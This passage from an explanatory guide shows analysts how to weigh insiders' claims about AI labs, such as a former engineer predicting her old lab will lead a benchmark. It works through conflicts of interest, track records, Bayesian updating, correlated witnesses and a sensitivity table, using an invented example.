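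Experts were also more likely to recommend the option that the decision maker already preferred, even when the experts earned the same from either option. They earned nothing if the decision maker rejected both, so they had a reason to suggest the more welcome one. A podcast guest may feel the same temptation when the host is convinced that Google is finished.

Listeners can't easily catch people who exploit a good reputation. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* shows that insiders can mislead investors repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because honest insiders' information is sometimes wrong too. Even incompetence takes a long time to detect. Someone who flips a coin has a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten yes-or-no forecasts right, while someone who is right 65% of the time has only a 51% chance, so ten results are not enough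 to tell them apart with any confidence.

### Which interest a statement goes against

Before giving someone credit for speaking against their interest, an analyst has to know which of their interests is strongest. Suppose a former Google engineer owns $1 million of Alphabet shares and a fifth of a start-up that competes with Google for staff. If the engineer says that Google will not have the top-ranked model within six months, the shares make this look like an honest admission, but the start-up probably matters more to the engineer, and the statement serves that interest.

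An analyst who makes the mistake of considering only the shares would use the earlier numbers and lower their belief from 30% to 12.5%. If the engineer's interests actually favour "no" and reverse one in five of the conclusions that Google will lead, belief should fall only to 18%, or to 23% if they reverse half of those conclusions.

A reputation for candour can be an interest too. A former employee who earns a living from a newsletter may gain subscribers by criticising their old lab, even while owning shares in it. Comparing how much money is at stake in each can help an analyst decide which interest is stronger. A few posts are very unlikely to change the value of the shares, but they could easily bring in subscribers. If it still isn't clear which interest is stronger, the analyst should weigh the claim under each assumption.

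### A procedure for analysts

The steps below apply this method to a claim by Ruth Calder, an invented engineer. Calder helped train models at a frontier lab, left nine months ago and owns $3 million of its shares. She tells a podcast that her old lab will be ahead of its rivals by summer. She points to its new data centre and to early results she saw before leaving, and says four former teammates agree with her.

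1. Rewrite the claim so that it can turn out to be false. "On top by summer" becomes "the lab will have the highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at some point in the next six months".

2. Estimate the probability without using Calder's opinion. The analyst finds that this lab was responsible for three of the last ten changes at the top of the index, and starts at 30%.

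3. Check the public argument and adjust the estimate if it contains anything new. The data centre is real, but the lab announced it a year ago and its rivals have built similar ones. The estimate stays at 30%.

4. Ask what the speaker could have seen, and when. Calder did work on training, so she probably saw the early results. But her inside knowledge is nine months old, and the lab may have changed its plans. The analyst guesses that someone with her knowledge and no shares would be right about 65% of the time.

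5. List the speaker's interests and decide which way each one pulls on this particular claim. Calder's shares favour a "yes". She has no start-up, no newsletter and no funding from a lab, so nothing obvious pulls the other way.

6. Estimate how likely the speaker would be to say this if the claim were true, and if it were false. The analyst guesses that the shares would reverse three in ten of Calder's unwelcome conclusions. That gives probabilities of about 0.75 and 0.55 for a "yes", and a likelihood ratio of 1.36. Belief rises from 30% to 37%. If she had said no, it would have fallen to 19%.

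7. Allow for overlap between witnesses. Calder and her four teammates worked together, so the analyst assumes that their errors correlate at 0.6 and counts them as 1.5 people. This raises belief to 40%. Treating them as independent would have given 67%. Even 40% may be generous, because Calder chose which teammates to mention and the analyst hasn't spoken to any of them.

8. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable guesses, and record the answer and the date when the result will be known.

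The table shows what happens to the final answer when the analyst changes one guess at a time.

| Change | Belief after hearing Calder and her teammates |
|---|---|
| No change | 40% |
| All five would say yes whatever the facts | 30% |
| They would say yes with probability 0.8 if true and 0.4 if false | 54% |
| Their errors correlate at 0.9 | 38% |
| Their errors correlate at 0.2 | 50% |
| The starting estimate is 15% | 22% |
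| The starting estimate is 50% | 61% |

The starting estimate matters most here, so an analyst with one spare hour would do better to study how often the lead changes than to investigate Calder's shares.

The same procedure works for a claim such as "AGI will arrive by 2030", but the analyst has much less evidence on which to base the guesses. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, and Calder's experience at one lab is little evidence about the whole field. The analyst might guess that there is a 60% chance she would make this claim if it is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Her forecast would then raise the analyst's belief in the claim from 30% to only 34%.

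Analysts don't always need a precise answer. Suppose an investor will back the lab only if it has at least a 60% chance of taking the lead. Of the guesses in the table, only a starting estimate of 50% gives an answer that high, so the investor can ignore Calder's shares and focus on whether 50% is realistic.
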